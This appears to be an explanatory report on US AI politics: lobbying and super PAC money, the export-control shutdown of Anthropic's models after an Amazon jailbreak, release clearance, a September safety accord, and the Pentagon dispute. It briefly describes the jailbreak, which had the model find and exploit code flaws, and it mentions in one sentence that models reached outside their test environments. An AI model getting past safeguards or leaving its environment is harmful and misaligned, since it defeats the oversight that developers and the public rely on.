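| Q4 2025 | 1.1 | — | about 6.7 | — | — | — | Washington Examiner |
| All of 2025 | 3.1 | — | 26.29 | 13.10 | 9.36 | 4.9 | Axios, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| Q1 2026 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | Axios, Tech Oversight |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.2 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 1.25 | Axios, Stan |
| Q3 2026 | part of 7.5 | part of 7.5 | 5.9 | — | — | part of 7.5 | Gold, POGO |

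A dash means there is no comparable figure. The second-quarter 2025 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are estimates based on later growth rates, and Meta's fourth-quarter figure is its annual total minus the other three quarters. Google's annual figure covers all of Alphabet, so it is broader than its quarterly figures.

The counts don't always agree. POGO found that the three companies' spending rose 23 percent from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $6.1 million in the second. But the company figures in the table add up to only $4.42 million for that quarter. POGO may have counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice by adding those firms' reports to the companies' own totals, which already include the fees. If the table's total grew at the same rate, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter. The Washington Examiner figures for late 2025 also look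 a little high, because they would bring Anthropic's total for the year to about $3.5 million instead of $3.1 million.

### Whose money goes into elections

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. Two networks of super PACs have dominated the fight over AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Public First was founded a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

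| Kind of donor | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta | Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project | "Tens of millions" pledged |
| Company | Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to Public First | $40 million, not for elections |
| Investors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Executive and spouse | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | Among its largest donors |
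| Executive and spouse | Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million |
| Executive | Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| Staff | Anthropic employees | The company's employee-funded committee | Up to $5,000 a year each |

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The press often calls the network OpenAI-linked, and it is linked through Brockman and the company's investors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI itself among the donors to AI political groups, but the largest donations to Leading the Future that reporters have traced came from individuals.

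Issue One (2025) reported that Meta has used company money and set up its own committees. The committees focus on state politics, so they barely appear in the totals for congressional races.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). It gave another $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction matters legally but may matter less in practice, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

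The identities of those other donors are mostly unknown. In spring 2026, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that nobody had disclosed the source of the money behind Public First's super PACs. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

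Anthropic's employee-funded committee works differently. Federal law lets it give directly to candidates, but only from voluntary personal contributions. The law also limits how much each employee can contribute and how much the committee can give each candidate. The company may pay the committee's running costs. Even if hundreds of employees gave the maximum, the committee would have far less money than either super PAC network.

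### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

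Earle reports that Public First Action itself gave $3 million to a PAC backing Bores. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, the money must have come from a source other than Anthropic.

Bores came second, although the side supporting him had more money. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted without clearly gaining an ally or advancing its policy. Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

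Before the vote, Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, suggested that the warning to other candidates would matter more than who won. She told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the super PACs were "sending a message" to candidates considering either position (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The result left that message unclear, because a candidate could conclude either that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in attacks or that supporting AI safety wins primaries.

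### The November results

The super PACs were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline."

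Most of the Republicans that either network supported also lost, according to a tally of the closest races in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Elon Musk, who spends heavily on elections for reasons that go well beyond AI, also backed a losing candidate in Texas, according to *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026).

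These losses don't show that the AI money backfired. Democrats won both houses of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. Opposition to data centers did help in some important races, but a voter angry about a nearby data center may have no view on whether federal law should override SB 53.

The super PACs' victories are just as hard to interpret. In *Election results*, White found that technology super PACs achieved their goal in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money in the primaries. Her count includes cryptocurrency groups, and a committee can easily get a good record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. The advertisements also tend to avoid mentioning AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior"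 and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his primary, but that doesn't show that voters wanted lighter AI regulation.

In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but donors can still benefit from the gratitude of an incumbent in a safe seat.

### Which side has more money?

The side that wants lighter regulation or federal preemption has raised much more. Leading the Future has $140 million, and the newer Innovation Council Action has pledged about $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta's committees add tens of millions more. The known contributions on the other side are $40 million from Anthropic and $1 million from Amodei, and Public First's undisclosed donors gave an unknown amount. The ratio of the known sums is roughly six to one before counting Meta, though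 it compares pledges with money that donors have actually handed over.

Published totals vary widely because they measure different things. The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and people connected with them, while Quartz (2026) counts at least $265 million in commitments through super PACs. A third total, $79 million, is what the super PACs spent on House and Senate races.

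Public First outspent Leading the Future in the most expensive race, and Leading the Future says it wants a national framework rather than no rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." The two networks disagree mainly about whether Congress should override state laws before passing strong ones of its own.

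The lobbying money can't be divided in the same way, because the filings don't record positions. Some of Anthropic's spending went toward safety standards and some toward its own dispute with the Pentagon, and only Anthropic knows how much went to each.

### Does the money buy influence?

The Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations that spend on politics "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for." Nvidia's experience in 2025 fits that view. Its lobbying budget grew to seven times its 2024 level, and the White House reversed a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. But Nvidia's chief executive also had direct access to the president, and by December 2026 Congress was moving to restrict the company's sales anyway.

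The 2025 fight over state AI laws is a better test, because Meta and Google openly supported a moratorium on them and Anthropic openly opposed it. In the quarter before the Senate voted, Meta and Google spent $9 million on lobbying of all kinds, about ten times as much as Anthropic. The Senate still rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, so money mattered less in this case than how broad the opposition was.

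High spending can also reflect a lack of political influence. Anthropic's lobbying spending reached record levels for the company in early 2026, while the government was blacklisting it and then restricting its models. A company with allies in the administration might have needed fewer lobbyists.

These figures don't measure deterrence. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of a super PAC, there is no record of it, and the super PAC doesn't have to spend anything. A super PAC's unspent money may deter legislators as much as its spending does, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

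## How do developers and the US executive settle when a model may be released?

No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 federal officials decided in practice when the public could use the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They sent Anthropic an export-control letter and OpenAI a request, then tested the models and negotiated with the companies until they were satisfied.

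### From voluntary promises to an executive order

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and other companies joined later. The commitments included letting outsiders test their models before release, protecting unreleased weights, and sharing information about risks with governments and one another. They were to last until regulation covered the same issues, but Congress passed no such law.

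President Biden made part of this compulsory that October by ordering companies to share safety test results with the government. The results had to cover whether users could trick a model into bypassing its guardrails, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. After President Trump scrapped the reporting requirements in 2025, the 2023 promises survived mainly in the companies' own safety frameworks and their testing agreements with CAISI.

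Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it. The signed order was nearly identical to the postponed version. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found that the main changes were adding the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted and cutting the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

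The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things:

- **A classified test of hacking ability.** The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
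- **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. The test covers only cyber capabilities and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a federal law to cover. The order also has no procedure to follow if the government finds something alarming.

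The order's clause on licensing only prevents officials from reading that section as authority to create a licensing system, though a White House official later told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company, quoted in a Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it and had received the government's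 approval for the release.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to jailbreak Fable 5 (get past its safeguards). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model.

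On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at Trump's direction, phoned Dario Amodei to say that the problem needed a quick fix and that a letter was coming. The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Amodei realized that the models would have to go offline and called back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

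The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that Amodei had refused what officials asked of him and that they had issued the order reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

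In the letter, Lutnick instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. There were also anonymous reports that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats them as unconfirmed.

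Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

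Anthropic later published stronger evidence. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, had already signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The government probably had good reason to ask for a fix, but nobody has published evidence that justifies withdrawing the models from every user in the world, or explained why a flaw in Fable's safeguards required trusted partners to lose Mythos.

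### Was the directive legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. The license requirement takes effect at once, without the usual public comment. He cited a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision before.

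The hardest legal question is whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The model's weights stay on American servers. Commerce can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but it would have to show that using a chatbot releases the technology behind it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that "a considerable stretch," for these reasons:

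- A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.
- Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.
- It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

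Commerce's best reply may be that distillation transfers some of the technology, because a foreign developer can train a rival model on Fable's answers without getting the weights. Anthropic's warnings about Chinese distillation help the government's case a little. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such items.

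The essay also points out that Lutnick used a rule about particular countries to exclude foreigners of every nationality. Lawfare was somewhat less critical of the government, finding "at least a facially plausible legal framework," which it thought the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had lacked.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good argument about software that people can copy, but the company that runs a closed model is a chokepoint, which is why one letter could remove Fable 5 worldwide by midnight.

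Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

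### The settlement

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. Tom Brown, a co-founder, went through the technical details with government specialists. According to a US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate and asked for more.

Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

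In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that he might require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technical fix, a newly trained classifier, which is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company reported that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, those harmless requests are being blocked for very little extra safety.

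The same post lists four commitments to the government, some of them extensions of work already under way:

1. Give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, before a broad release.
2. Tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the new safeguards.
3. Provide staff and computing power for joint research.
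4. Help to develop a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. One source told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on at least the first measure.

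### How OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was cleared

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On June 24 Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

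Two days later OpenAI released the model as a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies, whereas OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the strongest version could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw this as the quickest way to a broad release. It did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

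CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch, and the company announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." But a week earlier Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

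The official was right that OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, since the government had sent it no directive. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and refusing would have been a serious risk.

### The August framework

While these talks went on, officials were also writing the framework that the June order required. Anthropic had already spent weeks working with several agencies on the approach behind the order. In July, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both quietly lobbying for competitors with less capable models, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, to go through government reviews as well, and for officials to worry more about Chinese open models. Some competitors replied that the government should concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable and therefore potentially the most dangerous.

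Both positions are self-interested, and both have some merit. A review that slows only two companies gives the others time to catch up, but a model that can't do much damage doesn't need a month of government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed using an evaluation of models' capabilities to determine which ones needed a longer review. That would answer most of the objection to lengthy testing, because a rival with a weaker model would pass quickly.

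On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it.

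The fullest account of that meeting is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai that draws on reports from attendees. Advisers told the companies that for now the government would not ask to test open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore got at most half of what they wanted. Closed models from Meta or SpaceXAI could face review, but Meta could avoid it by publishing a model's weights, as it did with Muse Spark Open in October. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had all argued against early restrictions on open models.

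The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Developers can't recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. One reason for the exemption may be that officials can't compel Chinese developers to take part in a voluntary American program, but that doesn't explain why they also exempted American developers of open models.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask what standards it used to judge models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement as soft compliance, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were leading the work together, with nobody clearly in charge.

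### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft did not sign. Trump told agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments.

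Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
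3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the four commitments gives the government a role, so the accord adds nothing to the testing of models before release.

Nothing in the agreement is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Part of the third commitment will become legally binding in Illinois when the state's audit rules take effect in 2028. The companies also later promised to hire auditors by December 31, which at least gives outsiders a deadline to hold them to.

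Sacks welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned." Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which called the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who might serve on it.

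The accord is more specific about who inside a company is responsible for safety than the 2023 commitments were. It has the same basic weakness, because a company can break its word without legal penalty.

### Informal clearance or a statute?

Informal clearance is fast, which matters if a model is dangerous. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in one evening, without publishing its evidence or persuading a judge. It also got promises about future models that it might have struggled to demand under existing law. Because officials maintain that release is the company's decision, they can avoid blame if a model they cleared later does serious harm.

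The executive's power over releases is less secure than it looks because it depends on a disputed reading of export law and on companies that would rather negotiate than sue. If a developer went to court and won, the government could lose its quickest way to stop a dangerous model. Negotiating clearance also takes a lot of expert time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work that Trump's AI Action Plan gives it, more than five times its current budget.

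Developers also get some benefits from private talks. OpenAI launched publicly 13 days after its preview, and a formal licensing system might have taken longer. Altman called the talks "a very productive process." Private talks also sometimes keep a company's embarrassing flaws out of the newspapers.

The main problem for developers is uncertainty. If Anthropic's source is right, the company had the government's approval for Fable 5 and lost it three days after the launch. Nobody had told the company in advance what kind of jailbreak would be serious enough for it to lose approval. A statute could set that standard, give the government a deadline, require written reasons and provide for an appeal. This would help small developers most, because few of them can send a co-founder to Washington for two weeks or get a cabinet secretary on the phone. It would also help outsiders tell whether officials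 were punishing a company they disliked. Sacks denied this, but outsiders had no good way to check.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University, in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), find it ironic that the government blocked Anthropic's models just after Amodei had called for a government power to block models. They argue that a company that ties its strategy too closely to state power can have that power used against it. The warning is fair, but Amodei had asked for a power with rules attached, and Anthropic complained in June that the one the government used had none. The risk for Anthropic is that a statute would also give a hostile administration a blocking power that courts would uphold.

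OpenAI has less reason to want such a statute. Its blueprint would let a developer release a model regardless of what the government's testers found, and the company released GPT-5.6 fairly quickly under the informal system. The public would probably gain the most from a statute, since customers and outside researchers still don't know what standard either model had to meet.

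## What happens when a developer and the US government fall out?

Anthropic and the Trump administration have quarreled since spring 2025, first over lobbying and then over how the military may use Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). One federal court has since ruled against the government, but another has upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts, but other agencies kept asking for its newest models.

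### The quarrels of 2025

The White House wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, and in May 2025 Anthropic was lobbying Congress against it. Albergotti reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (2025) that officials complained at a White House meeting about this lobbying and about the company's hiring of former Biden staff. One Anthropic adviser, Ben Buchanan, had helped design the Biden administration's chip export rule and opposed President Trump's deal to let Gulf states import advanced chips. Officials were also annoyed by Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

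Albergotti noted that most technology companies disagreed with some of the administration's policies but tried to win favor and change them from inside. He thought this approach would have given Anthropic its best chance of influencing executive orders. But he also thought open opposition could benefit the company later, by attracting researchers who admired that stance or by helping it under the next president.

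The quarrel became more public in October, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

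Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

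Sacks was right that Anthropic can more easily afford to follow many states' rules than a start-up can. But he wrote this two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. And one company could not plausibly have caused the hundreds of state AI bills that OpenAI had complained about that March.

### How the Pentagon dispute unfolded

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The undisputed facts appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

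Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

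Relations worsened further when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question had raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

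On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is dangerous to the military, while invoking the Act implies that Claude is essential to it.

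Anthropic refused on February 26, and Amodei wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

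The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

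The best policy argument for the Pentagon is about democratic control, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war but can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If that's accurate, a commander might have needed a company's permission during an attack.

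Anthropic answered that it was not trying to command anyone. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets by itself, and that a developer knows more than its customer about where a model fails. On surveillance, he argued that lawful use was too weak a limit because lawmakers had written existing law before AI could do so much with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

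The argument from democratic control gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify making an unrelated contractor stop using Claude to write its marketing copy. However, other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from military systems. This could justify a ban on Claude in those systems, but not the much wider boycott that Hegseth announced.

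The surveillance limit seems to deserve more sympathy than the Pentagon gave it, because Congress could settle the question by updating the law and hasn't. Until it does, each supplier will have to decide what it is willing to sell.

### Two laws and two rulings

The case split in two because Hegseth had used two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, but they define the risk differently. One of them, the 2018 act, can also apply to contracts across the government, and Congress assigned challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

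| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the designation and the two public orders | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
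| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | Officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for protected speech. Michael's memo had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and nobody had recorded a concern about its trustworthiness until the dispute became public. Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, misread the law and failed to explain why milder measures would not be enough.

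The government's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

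The government's better argument was that Anthropic's safety advocacy hadn't caused the punishment, since the company had campaigned for years and officials acted only after it rejected the contract clause. Lin replied that the limits had been in force for two years while officials praised the company. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

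#### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit judges had seemed divided since the argument in May. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach," while Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the military would soon need a new model very different from the one it had tested, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

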